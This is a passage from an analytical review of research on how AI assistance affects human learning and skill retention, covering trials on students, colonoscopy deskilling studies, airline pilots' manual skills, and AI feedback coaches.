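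What the tests measured may matter even more. The students were tested on the topic, so an assistant that explained CRISPR or drafted a paragraph could leave them more time to learn what the test would cover. In the fraction trials, people practised solving problems and were then tested on solving problems, so copying an answer removed the practice they needed. This explanation fits the results, but none of these trials varied how closely the practice matched the test.

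Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised studies in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). These results do not support the conclusion that AI assistance generally harms learning. But the average is weak evidence about assistants that simply answer on demand, since many studies in this field test systems designed to teach.

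Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a trial much like Liu's and found no clear loss. They had 704 UK adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Their assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. People who had practised without AI got 65% of the test questions right, and those who had practised with the plain assistant got 62%.

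This small gap does not show that the assistant was harmless. The confidence interval runs from 58% lower odds of a correct answer with AI to 51% higher, and a loss the size of the one in Liu's second experiment would fall well within that range. The two trials' results may also differ because people used the assistants differently. Fewer than 40% of the people with Maier's plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, while 61% of the AI group in Liu's second experiment said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. Having to ask explicitly may have been enough to make some people try the problem first.

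Maier and colleagues also tested two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers. The first was metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, participants received a message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding next time. This feedback differs from a critic's comments because it addressed their use of the tool rather than their mathematics. The second was a points system that gave 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only 1 point if the person had asked for the complete answer.

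The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about 50%, but this estimate is uncertain because the ordinary confidence interval just includes no effect and the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the direction they predicted. People who received only the feedback scored 67% on the test, close to the 65% of those who never had AI. The feedback may have prevented a loss, but there is little sign that it made AI better than practising alone. The points system reduced overall use of the assistant but did not detectably improve test scores.

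Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 participants logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following five rules. Participants solved puzzles alone, practised for 20 minutes, then solved more alone. During practice, one group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated assistant for the position of one object at a time, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. Each answer gave part of the solution and was always correct.

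In the final phase, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no help and 87 for the group with expensive help. Cheap help may have slowed the growth of people's skill without making them less accurate. This result is tentative because the price made only a modest difference to how often people asked for help, and many people with access never used it.

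### What the researchers assigned and what people chose

These trials randomly assigned access to AI, the price of a request or the design of the assistant, but people mostly chose for themselves whether to ask for explanations or answers. Those who ask for explanations may be more interested or more able to begin with.

In Liu's second experiment, participants who used AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%. This gap may reflect differences between the participants rather than a benefit of asking for hints. The 37 people in the AI group who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. They had practised in nearly the same way as the controls, so the assistant is unlikely to explain their higher score. They were probably better at fractions or more determined. The groups had similar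 pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy questions and could have missed such differences.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their AI group and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

| How the programmers used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
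| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The table doesn't fit well with the expectation that critics teach. The programmers with the highest scores let the machine answer first and then studied its answer. Those with the lowest scores used it somewhat like a critic, giving it code to check, but they relied on it to solve the problems as well as find them. One group had only two people and the other four, so the difference could easily be chance, and struggling programmers had more reason to keep asking for help. Still, making an attempt may teach little if the machine then does all the correcting.

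The same caution applies to the other trials. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the students who had AI do the work for them, and later lost their gains, made up only 9% of the AI users, a handful of students. Maier and colleagues found that people who asked for more complete answers did worse on the test, but people with little confidence in their ability also asked for more answers. The researchers adjusted for confidence but could not adjust for everything that might make someone give up on a problem.

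Wu and colleagues measured the share of time people spent on each puzzle before asking for help, which is closer to measuring a first attempt. People who worked alone for longer improved more, and an extra minute alone during the 20 minutes of practice was associated with answers about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. How often they asked for help did not predict improvement. This pattern is consistent with the attempt mattering more than whether the person eventually gets help. But the participants chose when to ask, so the study cannot show that making people wait would help them as much.

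Better evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes identified six. In four of them, steering learners towards working with the AI rather than handing it the task raised later test scores. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 0.13 in one that required students to take notes, 0.22 in one that gave them written guidance and 0.78 in one that took them through a structured sequence of prompts. In the other two, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT, and another set of written guidance led students to paste in questions less often but did not improve their exam scores. These trials provide some causal evidence that how people use AI affects their learning, but the size of the effect varies widely, and telling people to use it well is not always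 enough.

### Trials that changed the order of work

A direct test of the human-first idea would give everyone the same help and vary only whether it came before or after their attempt. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) came close in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. They randomly assigned about 1,200 people to try high-school mathematics problems either before or after seeing the correct answer. They also varied whether people saw the answer alone or with an AI-generated explanation. Everyone then solved new but similar problems without help.

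The explanations led to better test results than answers alone, and they helped most when people had tried the problem first. This suggests that an attempt prepares people to learn from the machine's explanation, perhaps because they know which step they got wrong and can look for it. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that even explanations with mistakes led to more learning than the correct answer alone, though less than correct explanations did.

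The trial measured unaided skill after practice, which makes it more relevant here than a study of assisted accuracy, but the test came very soon after the practice. According to eSpark's *Research Roundup*, a summary by an educational software company, participants did two practice problems, played a game for a minute and then did two test problems. The trial was too short to show whether the benefit of trying first would last a week or build up over hundreds of problems.

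In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings at the start, while others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The study measured agreement, accuracy, time and confidence while the radiologists used the tool, but not whether either group became better at reading X-rays without it.

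If the AI is usually right, a radiologist who commits to a reading before seeing the AI's, and then sticks to it when it is wrong, may make the joint decision less accurate. The radiologist may still learn more, because they have practised searching the image and can compare their own reading with the AI's.

### The argument about never-skilling in medicine

The effect on learning could matter most in professional training, where people are supposed to learn skills they will use for decades. Liu and colleagues cite *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke and colleagues, 2026) for the concern that AI displaces the practice through which people develop lasting competence. Shen and Tamkin suggest that medical professionals who train with AI may not develop the visual skills needed to identify certain conditions.

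A trainee learning to read X-rays sees a limited number of cases. If a program marks the suspicious areas first, the trainee practises judging marks but gets less practice at searching an image and noticing that something is wrong. Their reports may look good throughout training because the program catches what they would have missed, so they could qualify without having learned to search well.

The trials support the first part of this argument, that people can learn less when they are given answers instead of attempting the work themselves. They give much less support to the claim that the loss would add up over years, because most lasted an hour or less and none of those described here followed medical trainees. A trainee also has supervisors, examinations and cases without AI, any of which might make up for the missing practice. The students at Middlebury College learned more with AI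 than without it, so a program that explained its findings could conceivably train doctors better than the present system does.

There is little evidence over longer periods. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in traditional ways. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. This suggests that a loss in learning can last for weeks, at least when the AI replaces ordinary studying.

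On the website *Codeforces*, programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the site from 2018 to 2025, looking for practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI. Stronger signs of reliance went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite programming competitions. The study attributes this difference to qualifying contests held without AI, which select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The data are observational, so other differences between the two groups may be responsible.

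If the explanation is right, medical schools could use unaided examinations to identify trainees who never formed a skill. But an examination only helps if it tests the part of the job that the program has taken over. A trainee who has always worked with marked X-rays could do well on questions about what a marked area shows, and the gap would appear only when they had to read an unmarked one.

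## How experienced practitioners lose skill they stop using

Unlike trainees, experienced doctors and pilots have already learned to work without a machine's help, so the risk for them is deskilling. People who stop doing a task get worse at it over months. The effect is less clear when they keep doing the task but a machine takes over part of it. In colonoscopy, one widely discussed study found that doctors working unaided detected fewer growths after their clinics introduced AI, but two later studies found no loss. Airline pilots who had spent most of their careers with automation could still handle an aircraft by hand, but many had trouble navigating and dealing with faults.

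### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, from laboratory exercises to medical and military procedures. After about 6.5 months without using a skill, people had lost, on average, half the accuracy they had gained in training. They took about 13 months to lose half their gain in speed. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't prove that any one person loses accuracy before speed.

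These averages are rough. In the dissertation behind the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), nearly half of the gaps between training and test were a week or shorter, so the estimates for longer gaps rest on fewer studies. Many tests also gave people several tries, which let them relearn the task and probably hid some of the loss. Occasional practice helped people stay accurate. Without it, the loss can be severe. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had certified.

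The meta-analysis can't show whether people forget movements faster than reasoning, because it covered only tasks with a physical component. An earlier one, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in tasks with greater cognitive demands. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested both kinds of skill in the same people. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

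Clinicians' own reports of losing skill are evidence that they are concerned, not that their skill has declined. Tatel, for example, cites reports from surgical residents who felt less proficient after a research post.

All of this research is about people who stopped, or nearly stopped, doing a task. A doctor who works with AI still does the task, often every day, so the 6.5-month figure does not apply directly.

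### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's colon and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any found. Detection software marks possible growths on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

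*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 expert doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, while the doctors got used to it.

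| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the loss seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

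The study is observational, as its title states, though some summaries call it a randomised trial, probably because it belongs to a larger project that is one. That project used the date to assign patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, so the comparison between 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it is fairly even. But the claim about deskilling rests on the fall from 28.4% before the doctors started using AI to 22.4% afterwards. That comparison was not randomised, and it had no control group of doctors who worked through the same months without any AI.

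### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The statistical adjustment accounts for age and sex, but it can't account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients.

Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to work through their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase, rather than the AI, might explain the result. Doctors with more patients may hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long the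 doctors spent inspecting the colon.

The 25.3% detection rate with AI gives this explanation some support. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, so one would expect the rate with AI to exceed the old unaided rate of 28.4%. It was lower, although that difference could be due to chance. The figures would look much like these if doctors were rushed every day in the second period and the software made up part of the shortfall. They would also look like this if the software had made doctors less attentive even while it was running.

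Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead from the same numbers that the randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors in the comparison group often used AI on other days. If that had already weakened their unaided work, the trials were comparing AI with doctors who were performing below their usual level.

The result may also depend on a few individuals. The five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell most. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain these larger drops, but not why the average fell.

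Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors are unlikely to have lost the skill through disuse. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. People who give up a skill entirely take about six months to lose half of what training gave them, so doctors who were still practicing this much should not lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months. A change in habits fits better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

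The journal published several replies. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, and concluded that doctors may wait for the software's marks instead of searching. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as "skill reallocation": when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the colon. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. This is a reasonable description of what a good tool might do, but the study didn't measure the other parts of the task, so it can't show that they improved. In their answer to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

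### Later studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a withdrawal test. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than counting adenomas.

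| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate was also higher after using AI than before, but this difference disappears after adjustment for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A small loss is therefore possible, but a fall of 31%, as in Poland, lies outside that range.

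The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work was measured, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI changes how attentively doctors search, the effect could wear off once they no longer have it. The choice of measure may also matter, because the Polish doctors seem to have missed mainly minor growths, and a count of polyps of at least 5 mm would leave out the smallest of these. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on. Some may have largely ignored it and so had little chance to come to rely on it.

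Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, as in Poland. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that alternating is enough to cause a loss. However, a gain from ordinary experience over the three years could hide a loss from AI. According to an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, developers of the software also co-wrote the study. The editorial wrongly states that the largest decline in the Polish study was among less experienced doctors, since that study did not include any.

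Some reports of "upskilling" concern work done with AI assistance. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, measured how accurately 30 doctors judged a polyp's type by eye. Over four years, the odds of a correct judgement rose by 3.4% a month when the doctors had AI. Without it, they rose by 1.1% a month, which could be chance. This is evidence that the doctors improved when working with the software, but not that their unaided skill improved.

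There is little evidence of deskilling across medicine as a whole. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. One observational study showed a loss of skill and two studies showed none, so it is too early to conclude that detection software makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

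Airlines have used automation for much longer. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg. Another system detects faults and recommends how to respond.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different systems in turn, and for the fault tests they disabled the warnings without telling the pilots.

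| Skill tested without its usual automation | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying an arrival | Off course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-flying an arrival | More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-flying an arrival | More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigating | Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
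| Navigating | Flew the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Handling a faulty altimeter | Followed it more than 300 feet off altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Handling false airspeed readings | Slowed until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 pilots |

Hand-flying was somewhat less precise than the autopilot, but the differences during the arrival were not statistically significant. Navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed that part of the test without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the old radio navigation equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. The errors happened because pilots did not continually check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

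The fault tests show a similar split. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, five pilots didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half set off the stall warning four or more times before they sorted out the problem.

The difference in practice doesn't fully explain this pattern. None of the pilots practised the old form of navigation, so it's no surprise that they were bad at it. But only two of the 16 ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and the group still did that fairly well. As in the 1971 experiment, well-learned control of the aircraft seems to hold up better without practice than the reasoning that goes with it.

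Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers' explanation is that pilots lose the skill unless they follow along while the computer navigates. But this is a correlation among 16 pilots, and it could also be that some are less attentive in everything they do.

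A more basic limit is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. They had no scores from before the years of automation and no comparison group, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not whether they had declined. Many of these pilots might have handled false airspeed readings just as poorly at the start of their careers.

Other studies found weaker hand-flying skills. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual approach on basic instruments. How recently they had practised predicted how precisely they flew better than their total experience did. These findings need not contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations,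 because a pilot can be noticeably rusty and still stay within 10 knots and 300 feet.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) described an analysis of flight data from one large airline, in which 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after switching off the autopilot during an approach. This suggests a weakness in manual flying, but without figures from earlier years it doesn't show that the pilots' skill had declined. According to the same article, pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's monitoring system, so they may not practise even when they are allowed to.

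### Which part of the task fades

In both professions, the machine took over only part of the task. Colonoscopy software takes over part of the search, while the doctor still steers the camera, judges what the marks show and removes the growths. If the Polish decline was real, it appeared in the search, which the doctors had shared with the software. They could evidently still handle the camera, since they reached the end of the colon in about 99% of the unaided examinations in both periods.

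Cockpit automation took over navigation and fault handling, at which pilots were weak, but it also took over the controls, which they still managed fairly well. Automating a skill therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make it fade quickly. The skills most at risk appear to be those that are automated and also depend on continuous thinking, such as keeping track of a position or comparing instruments.

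None of these studies tested a critic, so applying their findings to a human-first arrangement requires inference. In that arrangement, people must do the work needed to make a proposal themselves. A radiologist who records a reading first has to search the whole image, and a pilot who states the next heading before the computer displays it has to know where the aircraft is. Machine-first automation removes the need for these skills, so a human-first arrangement should keep them in use.

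This only works if making the proposal exercises the skill in question. A doctor who proposes a diagnosis from an already marked image still gets little practice at searching. In live colonoscopy, a growth may also be out of view by the time the doctor has committed to an answer. The software would have to delay its marks by a few seconds or prompt a second look, which takes time.

A critic also takes over part of the task, the checking of finished work. Technologists using AIDA, the critic for identifying antibodies, still had to rule out each antibody themselves, but they could rely on the program to flag a conclusion based on an unreliable cell. Casner's pilots had trouble with a similar kind of checking. They noticed when a reading looked odd but often failed to compare it with another instrument. If the same pattern holds for critics, their users should stay good at producing proposals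 and be most likely to lose the habit of looking for their own mistakes.

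## How a critique teaches the person who made the proposal

People who use an AI critic may also learn from its comments and make fewer mistakes in the first place. In a trial with 968 people, those who received AI comments on their attempts improved much more than those who only practised. However, that trial tested people within minutes, and studies with later or more independent tests have had mixed results. The content and timing of the comments both seem to matter.

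### The steps from a comment to a lasting change

Suppose someone hears that a colleague has lost her job and writes back that she should update her CV. A critic comments that the colleague didn't ask for advice and may want to talk about how she feels. For the comment to have a lasting effect, the writer has to notice it, understand the reason for it and change the message. The writer also has to hold back advice months later, when a different colleague has bad news and no critic is running.

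A machine critic may miss a fault or object to sound work, and people can learn a machine's errors. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students. Some of the students practised a diagnostic task with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of case. When they later worked alone, they got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had practised without AI. The AI gave advice rather than criticism, but a critic that was consistently wrong could presumably teach its errors in the same way.

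Many people don't act on a comment even when it is sound. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,037 university students who wrote study materials for their courses and could get AI comments on them before submitting. When the comments simply appeared, the estimated chance that a student acted on them was 14%. When students had to start a conversation with the AI themselves, it was 0.1%. It was 26% when the software had students select suggestions, judge whether they were relevant and then discuss them with the AI. The three versions went to successive groups of students rather than randomly chosen ones, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

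A writer can act on a comment without understanding it. If the critic supplies a better sentence, the writer can paste it in and learn nothing. Even a writer who understands the point may fail to apply it later, because they have forgotten it or don't recognise that it applies to a new situation. A study that measures only revisions can't detect either problem.

### A trial of comments on people's own conversations

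The clearest modern test of whether such comments teach is an experiment on supportive conversation by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. Each of the 968 participants had three text conversations of about four minutes each. In each one, they tried to support a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had died.

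The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group only had the three conversations. Another also watched two videos, each under a minute long, in which an expert explained how to make people feel heard. In the third group, an AI coach read each participant's conversation and commented on it before the next one began. Its comments averaged about 120 words, and participants could ask the coach questions. The last group had both the videos and the coach.

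A language model scored every conversation on three desirable behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that one has understood) and three undesirable ones (giving unwanted advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's feelings). The table compares the first conversation with the average of the next two. "Reliably" means that a person's score changed by more than measurement error would explain.

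| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Practice and videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| Practice and AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Practice, videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

Scores from a few short conversations are noisy, so only a large change counts as reliable for any one person. Coached participants outside the 21.6% may therefore have learned something too. The average effect of almost one standard deviation is large for such a short intervention.

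This design avoids the main problem with the trial of the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, in which students had a checklist and an instructor as well as the critic. The control group did the same practice without the comments. The coach gave no comments during the conversations, so participants had to apply what it had told them unaided. Because each conversation was about a different trouble, they could not simply correct their previous reply. Participants used a full phrase the coach had recommended in only 1.3% of conversations, although they reused shorter fragments such as "it sounds like" in about a quarter.

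The coach also had larger effects than the videos on four of the six behaviours. This suggests that people learn more from comments on their own attempts than from general advice, but the coached group received more instruction and could ask questions, which may also explain the difference.

Participants' high opinions of their own work help explain why comments were useful. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. People who think they already do something well have little reason to change how they do it, so practice alone may not help them.

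But the trial did not test retention. The second conversation immediately followed the first round of comments, and the whole experiment took about 20 minutes. Participants may also have partly learned how to get high scores from the model, since GPT-4o both wrote the comments and did the scoring, using the same six behaviours. Someone who learned to ask questions and avoid advice would score higher whether or not a real person in trouble would have felt better.

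Kumar and colleagues checked the scores against human opinion by showing 150 people pairs of conversations and asking which would make someone feel more heard. Participants chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points and 93% of the time when they differed by 10, so the scores do reflect something people value. But the average gain from coaching was only 2.9 points. The researchers estimate that observers would prefer a conversation with that advantage about two-thirds of the time, although the curve they fitted to the choices implies closer to 58%. Many of the improvements would be hard for an observer to notice.

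### Instructions, questions and explanations

A critic can tell people what to change or ask questions that lead them to find the problem themselves. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (2025), Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues compared the two approaches over a semester with 329 students in a design and programming course. The students wrote practice questions and other study materials for one another, and an AI commented on their drafts.

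For a multiple-choice question about web design, the directive comments told the student to reword the question and suggested a more believable wrong answer. The reflective comments asked whether the question would make sense without the answer options and whether one option stood out. A third group received a mix of instructions and questions.

Students revised their work after 21% of the directive comments, 12% of the reflective ones and 28% of the mixed ones. They revised significantly less often after reflective comments than after the other two types, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fan interprets this as a sign that comments can be too demanding for novices, who may not know how to turn a question into a change.

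Alsaiari and colleagues suggest instead that some students thought about the reflective comments and decided to keep what they had. The timings show little sign of this. The typical student in the reflective group submitted about a minute after receiving the comments, slightly sooner than the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

The trial measured what students did with comments in front of them but did not test them unaided. Fan lists it among the experiments showing that the design of AI assistance affects unaided ability, but the trial can't support that conclusion. The quality of the finished materials did not differ detectably between the groups, so the extra revisions may not have been worth much unless they taught the students something.

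A critic can also choose between explaining the situation and naming the right action. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play the end of a game of Connect Four or Othello with help from a chatbot that knew the best move, then play similar positions alone. Among the 111 people who played Othello with the chatbot, those who received more descriptions of the board did somewhat better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.23), while those who were told where to play more often did somewhat worse (−0.24).

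These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not assign the type of message. The chatbot mostly responded to what people asked for, and asking for a solution multiplied the odds that it would name the best move by about 13. People who ask for moves may differ from people who ask about the position, so the messages may not have caused the difference in later play. Still, requests for solutions were correlated with better results while the chatbot was available and worse results once it was gone, as one would expect if people were getting moves without learning how to choose them.

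Asking for criticism may lead to more informative replies. Questions about a move already made, such as whether it was a mistake, were much more likely than other messages to get a description of the board. When Li and colleagues reworded real messages as questions of this kind and sent them to the chatbot again, it also became more likely to describe the board. This shows that the form of a question affects the help a person gets, but not that the help makes them a better player.

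### Explaining why the person's own answer is wrong

Most AI explanations justify the AI's answer. Someone who gave a different answer may accept the explanation and still not know where their own reasoning failed. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted the choice a person was likely to make and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved later unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making assisted decisions less accurate.

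This result is encouraging for critics, because a critic has the person's proposal and does not need to guess it. The Transfusion Medicine Tutor, for example, could object to the particular cell a student had relied on.

The best evidence that a correction aimed at a person's own error can have a lasting effect comes from an experiment on beliefs. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who each strongly believed a popular misconception about psychology. One group discussed the misconception with an AI that addressed their personal reasons for believing it, another read a textbook-style refutation, and the third talked to an AI about something neutral. Participants rated the strength of their belief from 0 to 100.

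| Time after the session | Personalised dialogue compared with neutral dialogue | Personalised dialogue compared with textbook refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 37 points lower | 10 points lower |
| 10 days | 30 points lower | 13 points lower |
| 2 months | 21 points lower | 8 points lower |

The personalised dialogue still had an advantage over the neutral dialogue after two months. Its lead shrank, but much of this seems to be because people in the neutral group also came to believe the misconception less. Giving up a false belief is easier than learning a skill, since it takes no practice and can happen in one conversation. But a critic that explains an error is partly trying to change a belief, such as the belief that any non-reacting cell rules out an antibody.

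### Better drafts without better test scores

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments that lead to better revisions also help people learn more. In the study, 354 students in an introductory economics course wrote essays on topics such as a tax on agricultural water, received comments from teaching assistants and then revised. For a randomly chosen half of the students on each assignment, the teaching assistants could use, edit or reject comments drafted by an AI. They wrote comments for the other half without AI.

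The comments the AI drafted were mostly questions rather than answers. If a student had discussed only the tax's effect on consumers, a typical comment was "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" Comments written with AI were nearly twice as long as those written without it and covered more of the marking criteria. Students who received them improved their essays by 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for the others. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft and other factors, the difference was 5 points.

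The students then took a test on the same economic ideas. Those who had received the AI-assisted comments averaged 59% and the others 56%, and the adjusted difference was close to zero. The adjustment may slightly understate the effect of the comments, because it holds the quality of the final draft constant and students might have learned more by writing a better draft. Based on the study's own figures, however, including that effect would add only about half a percentage point.

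The trial shows that more thorough criticism can improve an essay without detectably improving what the student knows. It doesn't show that criticism teaches nothing, because both groups received criticism. Lu and colleagues think the students had too little practice, since each idea typically came up only once in a revision. A student who adds a sentence about producers has dealt with the comment, but has not had to remember the point in another essay. Also, GPT-4o scored the essays, using the same method that had produced the suggested comments, while people who did not know which comments a student had received marked the test. The improvement appeared only in GPT-4o's scores, which is another reason to test independently what coached people have learned.

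### Learning from being told right or wrong

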